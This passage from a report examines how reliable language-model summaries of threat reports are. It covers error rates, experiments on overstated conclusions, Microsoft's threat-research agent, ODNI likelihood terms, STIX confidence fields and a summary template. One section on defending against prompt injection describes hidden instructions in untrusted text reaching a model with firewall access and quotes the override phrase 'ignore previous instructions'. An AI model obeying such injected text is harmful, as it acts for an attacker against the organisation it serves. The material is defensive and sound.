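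G DATA warns that a flawed malware report gains credibility when reputable news sites share it, even if none of them has examined the malware. In their CyberScoop article, Sullivan and Callow warn that a company's reaction can also seem to confirm the story. For example, if a customer suspends its connection to the supposed victim as a precaution, the next summary might cite the suspension as evidence of a breach. An attacker who planted the original story would benefit from the same process.

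A second model isn't necessarily an independent check. If both models search the web, they may find the same copied pages. Even when they read different copies of a report, they may make similar mistakes. In the August 2026 study of medical papers, several models often left out the same information.

### Why incident reports can't give an error rate

An error rate needs a count of all the summaries people used, including the good ones, and none of the four reports has one. The number of published incidents depends on several unknown quantities:

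published incidents = summaries used × error rate × share of errors that people notice and publish

Suppose analysts read a million summaries and ten incidents become public. If 0.1% of the summaries contained a serious error, there were 1,000 errors and 1% of them became public. If 10% contained one, there were 100,000 errors and 0.01% of them became public. Both error rates fit the ten incidents, although one is a hundred times the other.

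The incidents that become public are also unlikely to be typical. A company can immediately spot a made-up breach of its own systems, and a researcher can spot an interview he never gave, but often nobody notices when a summary leaves out a caveat. Reported incidents will therefore tend to overrepresent inventions relative to omissions. Two anonymous accounts might also describe the same event.

Curl's recent experience shows what a proper count looks like. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for flaws, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers assessed every one, with the results that Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, published:

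| Maintainers' verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The one that was completely wrong had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

Even with a full count, the error rate depends on what counts as an error. Of the 45 findings, 89% were wrongly reported as vulnerabilities, but 91% identified a real problem in the code. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks they label bugs as vulnerabilities too readily. A bounty programme that pays only for vulnerabilities might call most of these findings invalid, which could partly explain why Google and curl describe AI-written reports so differently. Curl had also recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, so more of the findings would probably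 have qualified a year earlier.

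## Practices that keep summaries reliable, and how well they have been tested

Researchers have tested only a few of the practices that could make summaries more reliable. The others rest on logic, official advice or long use in intelligence work. The table lists the practices roughly from strongest to weakest evidence.

| Practice | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Give the model full documents and specific instructions against overstatement | Controlled test on 61 questions with two models |
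| Add searches, database checks and expert feedback | Before-and-after scores at Microsoft, but no separate test of each part |
| Copy hashes, addresses and CVE identifiers with ordinary code | Follows from how exact matching works, no trial on summaries |
| Limit what the model can do after reading untrusted text | Official recommendation, with tests of a few filters |
| State likelihood, confidence and source quality separately | Recommendation only |
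| Use a fixed summary template | Recommendation only |

### Full documents and specific instructions

The best evidence comes from a further experiment by Singha Roy and colleagues, who used SmoothScore to compare four ways of producing a research report. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered the same 61 questions. They first searched the web as usual. In another version, they received the full text of the documents that their original reports had cited, with web search switched off. The researchers also ran both versions with extra instructions, which told the models to:

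- give the conditions under which a result held and not generalise beyond them
- point out disagreements between sources
- avoid building a stronger conclusion out of separate findings
- avoid conclusive wording unless the sources clearly justify it
- admit when the sources don't support a conclusion

The table shows the share of main conclusions that were materially misleading (a score of 3 or more).

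| Version | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

For Luna, the instructions alone removed about 4 percentage points and the documents alone removed 6, but the two together removed 17. This makes sense because a model can state a test's conditions only if it has the passage that describes them. The improved reports contained about a tenth fewer main conclusions but were 30% to 40% longer, so the models hadn't simply written less.

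One question was how hospitals could overcome technical and legal barriers to training a shared model. Luna recommended a combination of safeguards, and its conclusion scored 3 both with web search and with the full documents. When it also had the instructions, Luna made the same recommendation but added that the documents didn't show that the safeguards would eliminate either kind of barrier, and this conclusion scored 1.

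The test has several weaknesses. The instructions closely match the faults that SmoothScore measures, and the scoring rules don't penalise needless caution. A model could therefore improve its score by hedging conclusions that the evidence firmly supports, and too many hedges might lead a security team to delay an urgent patch. The prompt that supplied the full documents also restricted the model to that evidence, so part of the gain may come from the restriction. GPT-5 scored all the reports, and the researchers don't report a separate human check of the improved ones. The questions were also about AI research rather than threats.

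Full documents also use more tokens. In a related test, in which the models revised finished reports, the cited documents came to about 117,000 tokens for Luna and 324,000 for Sonnet 5. Supplying only the evidence that SmoothScore had collected took 11,000 and 65,000 tokens and improved the reports' marks slightly more. However, collecting that evidence takes many model calls. A model reads each pairing of a conclusion with a document three times, so seven conclusions and nine documents make 63 pairs and require 189 calls. A team that summarises one threat report at a time can avoid this step, because even a long report is usually short enough to supply in full.

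The wording of a question may also matter. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more smoothing when the model was asked which of two approaches was more promising, perhaps because it dropped qualifications to justify a choice, but they didn't measure this effect. A cautious analyst could still ask "Under what conditions did each filter work?" instead of "Which filter is best?"

### Why asking for accuracy backfired elsewhere

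These results seem to conflict with Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalised summary. Their models had the whole text, so missing source text can't explain the difference. The fairest comparison is therefore between the two versions with full documents, where the added instructions roughly halved the share of overstated conclusions for both models.

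The wording of the instructions is a plausible explanation. A model told to avoid inaccuracies can still write "the treatment is effective", because that sentence may look accurate. An instruction to state the conditions of the test requires specific information, such as who received the treatment. The models were also newer, and the two studies measured different things, since a change of tense alone wouldn't normally raise a SmoothScore.

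Nobody has tried both sets of instructions on the same models with the same measure, so it is unclear how much each difference matters. The longer instructions may not work with a security team's own model. The team can test this by having the model summarize a sample of past threat reports with and without them. Analysts can then compare the summaries, counting needless hedges as well as missing caveats.

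### What the rates mean for a brief with seven conclusions

The reports in the experiment had about seven main conclusions each. If p is the chance that a conclusion is materially overstated, and errors are independent, the chance that none of the seven is overstated is:

P(none) = (1 − p)^7

This gives about 9% (0.71^7) with Luna's web search and about 41% (0.88^7) with full documents and instructions. For Sonnet 5, the chance rises from about 0.1% to 13%.

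Luna's errors are probably not independent, since one missed document or badly worded question could distort several conclusions in the same brief. If either all of a brief's conclusions were overstated or none were, 71% of the original briefs and 88% of the improved ones would have no overstated conclusions. The real figures probably lie between these and the figures that assume independence. Either way, the average number of overstated conclusions per brief falls from about 2.0 to 0.8.

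The judge may also have been too strict. In a separate sample, a human annotator agreed with GPT-5 on only 62% of the conclusions it had scored 3 or more. If that share applied here, the chance of a brief with no overstated conclusions would rise from about 25% to 58%, not counting any overstatements that GPT-5 missed.

Spot checks by human reviewers therefore aren't enough. At the improved rate, and if errors are independent, about 59% of Luna's briefs would contain at least one overstated conclusion, but a reviewer who checked one conclusion at random would find a problem only 12% of the time. Checking all seven conclusions takes much longer. A reasonable compromise is to check every conclusion that would lead someone to patch, block or shut something down, and to label the rest as unchecked.

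The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man similarly recommends human review for outputs with serious consequences, but offers no evidence on how many errors such reviews catch.

### Microsoft's Threat Research Agent

Microsoft's threat-intelligence division combines several practices in its Threat Research Agent. Chen and colleagues describe how it works:

1. A language model reads an article about an incident and writes search queries.
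2. The system searches the web and Microsoft's own databases for more information.
3. Models discard irrelevant pages and select the most useful of the rest.
4. A model drafts a report, with links to the sources of any added material.
5. Checking tools compare indicators and ATT&CK techniques with outside databases such as VirusTotal.
6. Analysts review and correct the draft, and developers use their feedback to improve the prompts.

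On Microsoft's benchmark, the agent was more precise than the same models working alone, but the gains were modest.

| Measure | GPT-4o | o3-mini | GPT-4o, fine-tuned | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators, precision | 0.82 → 0.85 | 0.85 → 0.89 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.69 → 0.75 |
| Techniques, precision | 0.28 → 0.31 | 0.35 → 0.42 | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.18 → 0.21 |
| Techniques, recall | 0.23 → 0.22 | 0.18 → 0.16 | 0.18 → 0.18 | 0.14 → 0.14 |

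The paper's discussion puts the improvement in indicator precision at 26 percentage points, but the results show 2 to 5. The 26 may be a misplaced decimal point, since GPT-4o gained 2.6 points. The discussion also gives o3-mini's starting technique precision as 0.28, which was GPT-4o's score. A summary based only on the discussion would repeat both mistakes.

Descriptions of attackers improved more than explanations of root causes. Their accuracy score rose from 1.5 to 2.7 out of 5 for GPT-4o and from 2.4 to 3.7 for the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, while explanations of root causes improved by only 0.1 to 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues present the scores for attacker profiles as expert evaluations, but GPT-4o assigned them and may have given higher scores simply because the profiles had more detail.

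Analysts did find some of the added detail useful. In a case involving hijacked MikroTik routers, the agent reported that many of the devices came with an administrator account that had a blank password. The reviewing analyst had read several articles about the attack without noticing this. But the same report, printed in the paper's appendix, lists the use of valid accounts as a technique with "high" confidence and gives the attackers' use of stolen credentials as the reason. Nothing else in the report mentions stolen credentials, and attackers wouldn't need them to log in to an account with a blank password.

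Checking hashes against a database also has limits. In a report on an attack on Ivanti's remote-access products, VirusTotal had a record of only one of the four listed hashes. The other three weren't necessarily wrong, because a database may not yet contain new malware. A system that deleted every unconfirmed hash could remove the most recent and useful ones. A match also doesn't show that a known file belongs to the incident in the report.

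Searching for more material can also bring in claims that don't belong. For a report on malware called EAGERBEE, where analysts suspected a link to other activity but hadn't confirmed it, a reviewer thought the agent had pulled in "too much". GPT-4o also took about four times as long to extract indicators within the agent as it did alone, although using the agent made it slightly faster at identifying techniques.

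Chen and colleagues tested the agent only as a whole, so their results don't show whether the searches, the database checks or the feedback helped most. A small security team that can adopt only one of these has little evidence to guide its choice.

### Copying identifiers with ordinary code

A language model generates a file hash piece by piece, so it can change a character. Suppose it miscopies one character in every 10,000. A SHA-256 hash has 64 characters, so a list of 50 hashes has 3,200. The chance of at least one mistake in the list is 1 − 0.9999^3200, or about 27%. Ordinary software can copy the same list without changing anything.

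A team could set this up in four steps:

1. Before the model reads the report, software finds every string in the form of a hash, IP address, domain name or CVE identifier.
2. The software replaces each one with a label, such as HASH-1.
3. The model writes the summary using the labels.
4. The software replaces the labels with the original values and lists any identifiers that the summary left out.

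The list in the last step is as important as the copying, because it shows omissions that a reader of the summary couldn't see. Software can also look up each CVE identifier in the public catalogue and check that the product listed there matches the one in the summary. That would catch a correctly copied identifier attached to the wrong product.

The software has to account for defanging, a common practice in which writers alter an address, such as by writing "example[.]com", so that nobody opens it by accident. If the software doesn't convert these addresses back, it could miss them or treat two versions of one address as different. It will also miss identifiers in screenshots unless it can read text in images.

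The argument for using code to copy values is based on reasoning and on the copying errors that Peterson found, not on a trial of finished summaries. The method guarantees only that each value matches the source. The model could still attach HASH-1 to the wrong program, describe a harmless domain as malicious, or treat a Git commit identifier as a file hash. A person or a separate check has to verify what the summary says about each value.

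### Limiting what the model can read and do

No known method completely prevents prompt injection, so official guidance concentrates on limiting the damage. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the British government's NCSC, recommends controls that don't depend on a language model. For example, a hidden instruction can't make a system change a firewall if the system doesn't have permission to do so.

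The post endorses a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A model that reads a stranger's blog post should therefore have no more access to the company's systems than the stranger has. It could write a draft, but not read internal tickets, send email or add a domain to the list of trusted sites.

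This makes the summariser less convenient, because its summaries can't show whether the company uses the affected product. A separate program could check by searching the company's inventory for the product name and version given in the reviewed summary, which would keep the inventory out of any prompt that contains the attacker's text.

The restriction also has to cover later uses of the summary. If a model repeats a hidden instruction in a summary, and a second model with access to the firewall reads it a week later, the instruction could take effect even though the first model had no special access. Summaries of outside material should stay marked as untrusted wherever the company stores them.

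David C also suggests marking outside text as data, for example with XML tags, to make injection harder. In Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, such marking gave summaries only limited protection against the most effective injection. David C is more sceptical of filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection completely.

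Attackers usually need several attempts to get an injection right, so logs of the model's inputs, outputs and failed actions may reveal an attack before it succeeds. These logs can contain sensitive information, and someone has to review them. David C advises that if a team can't accept the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man recommends that software never change security settings, run scripts or send messages automatically based on a model's output. It classes summarising public, non-sensitive material as a safer use if people check the results, and security configuration as a riskier one. A threat report summary can move from the safer category to the riskier one when someone copies an address from it into a blocking rule.

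Cisco's process for handling threat reports includes a further safeguard, according to Swanda and colleagues. Before releasing a new detection rule, its team tests the rule on a stored collection of prompts to make sure it doesn't block legitimate use. A security team could similarly search its recent network traffic for an address before blocking it. If hundreds of employees use the address every day, the summary or its source may be wrong, or the address may belong to a shared service.

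### Separating likelihood from confidence

Intelligence agencies had to deal with vague language long before language models existed. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, sets rules for their analysts in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on the intelligence community's website.

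The directive gives analysts two sets of terms for likelihood and strongly discourages them from mixing the two.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
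| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts who give both a likelihood and a confidence level, which describes the evidence behind the estimate, must not put the two in the same sentence. For example, they could write: "The group is likely to target other hospitals. We have low confidence in this judgement because it depends on one unconfirmed report." A summary that kept only the first sentence would lose the warning about the evidence.

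ODNI also requires analysts to separate information from assumptions and judgements, and to describe anything that affects a source's credibility, such as its age, its motives or the possibility of deception. A summary of a vendor's threat report could, for example, state that the vendor examined the malware itself but only assumed that two attacks were connected.

These rules would help model-written summaries mainly by preserving the original author's distinctions. The model should copy the author's terms for uncertainty rather than choose its own, since even GPT-5.4 used only a few moderate ones in the experiment by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues. It also shouldn't convert a vendor's "likely" into 55% to 80% unless the vendor uses the same scale. If the source gives no confidence level, the summary should state that.

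Official use doesn't prove that the system works well. In a paper completed in 2019 and released in 2024, the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, argued that agencies had never agreed on what confidence levels mean. They used different criteria, analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default, and senior officials found the statements confusing. The paper considered refining or replacing the levels and called for more research on whether they are useful.

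They also pointed out that likelihood and confidence aren't fully independent. It makes little sense to call an invasion "almost certain" with "low confidence", because weak evidence rarely justifies near-certainty. A security team could have software flag this combination for review. Research is still lacking on whether separate scales reduce errors in model-written summaries or help readers notice them.

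### Turning confidence into a number

STIX files have an optional confidence field. OASIS (2025), the organisation that publishes the standard, defines it as a number from 0 to 100 that gives the creator's confidence that their data is correct. If the field is missing, the confidence is unspecified, and software shouldn't fill in 0 or 50, because that would record a judgement nobody made.

Under the OASIS rules, anyone who republishes an item with changes or omissions has to give it a new identifier and becomes its creator. The item's confidence number then represents the new creator's judgement, not the original vendor's, so a team that shares a shortened item should not copy the vendor's number without checking the data itself. The rules also recommend a "derived-from" link to the original so that readers can find the full version.

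Organisations may already have another scale. The Admiralty Code uses a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information. The two can differ, because a reliable vendor may pass on a doubtful claim. According to dogesec, which produces threat intelligence in STIX, the format has no simple standard way to store the whole code. A common software library converts only the number:

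| Admiralty credibility | STIX confidence |
|---|---|
| 1, confirmed by other sources | 90 |
| 2, probably true | 70 |
| 3, possibly true | 50 |
| 4, doubtful | 30 |
| 5, improbable | 10 |
| 6, truth cannot be judged | No value |

Converting a confidence rating from one scale to another can change its meaning. A threat-intelligence product documented in EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 Common Properties* labels any value from 30 to 69 as "medium" confidence. If an analyst rates a claim "doubtful" and the library converts that to 30, a colleague using the product will see "medium". The product also keeps the original number, but a model that summarises only the label would lose it.

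Converting a rating from one scale to another can also overstate it. A contributor to an OASIS mailing list worried that one tool's "high" confidence could become a 1 on the Admiralty scale, the rating for information confirmed by other sources, even if no other source had confirmed it. The safest practice is to keep the original rating, the name of its scale and the name of whoever assigned it.

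### A summary template

A template can combine several of these practices by giving each caveat its own place. Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, publishes an advisory about its VPN gateway, a device that lets employees connect from outside the office. The advisory, dated 12 November 2026, contains the following information:

- Larkfield's researchers ran their own code on a gateway without a password in all 20 attempts.
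- They used version 8.2 in a laboratory, with the remote administration page switched on. The page is off by default.
- They didn't test version 7.
- One customer has reported an attempted attack, but Larkfield can't confirm it.
- Larkfield considers attacks within 30 days likely. It has low confidence in this estimate.
- Version 8.2.4 fixes the flaw.

A careless summary might read: "Attackers are exploiting a Larkfield VPN flaw with a 100% success rate." It turns a laboratory result and an unconfirmed report into a current attack on every customer. The template would produce something more useful:

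| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | An attacker can run code on a Larkfield gateway without a password if the remote administration page is on. Version 8.2.4 fixes the flaw. |
| Test conditions | Laboratory test of version 8.2 with the page on; 20 successes in 20 attempts. |
| Caveats | The page is off by default. Larkfield didn't test version 7. The only reported attack is unconfirmed. |
| Likelihood | Larkfield considers attacks within 30 days "likely". It doesn't name a scale. |
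| Confidence | Larkfield has "low" confidence in that estimate. It doesn't explain why. |
| Source passage | Section 2: "The attack worked in all 20 attempts with remote administration enabled." |
| Date | Advisory: 12 November 2026. Summary: 5 December 2026. |
| Check before action | Which gateways run version 8.2 or 7? Is the page on? Has Larkfield updated the advisory? |

The caveat about the administration page could change what the team does. If the page is on for any gateway, the team should probably switch it off immediately and install the update as soon as possible. If it is off on every gateway, the team may be able to wait until the next scheduled maintenance to install the update. The team should ask Larkfield about version 7, because an untested version isn't necessarily safe.

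The model can draft most of the fields, but ordinary software should insert the dates and version numbers and check that the quoted passage appears word for word in the advisory. It should also display the surrounding paragraph, since a caveat may be in the next sentence. Every field needs to allow "not stated in the source", or the model may invent an entry.

Even a well-designed template can fail. The model might write "none" under caveats because it overlooked a footnote, and readers may trust that answer more than they would trust a summary that didn't mention caveats. Analysts may start approving the fields without reading them. If Larkfield's own advisory contains a false statement, perhaps because an attacker altered it, the passage will match and the summary will still be wrong.

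Filling in every field for all seven conclusions in a brief would also take time and make the document long, so the team could use the full template only for conclusions that require action. A person should answer the questions in the last field, using the company's records and a fresh copy of the advisory from Larkfield's website.
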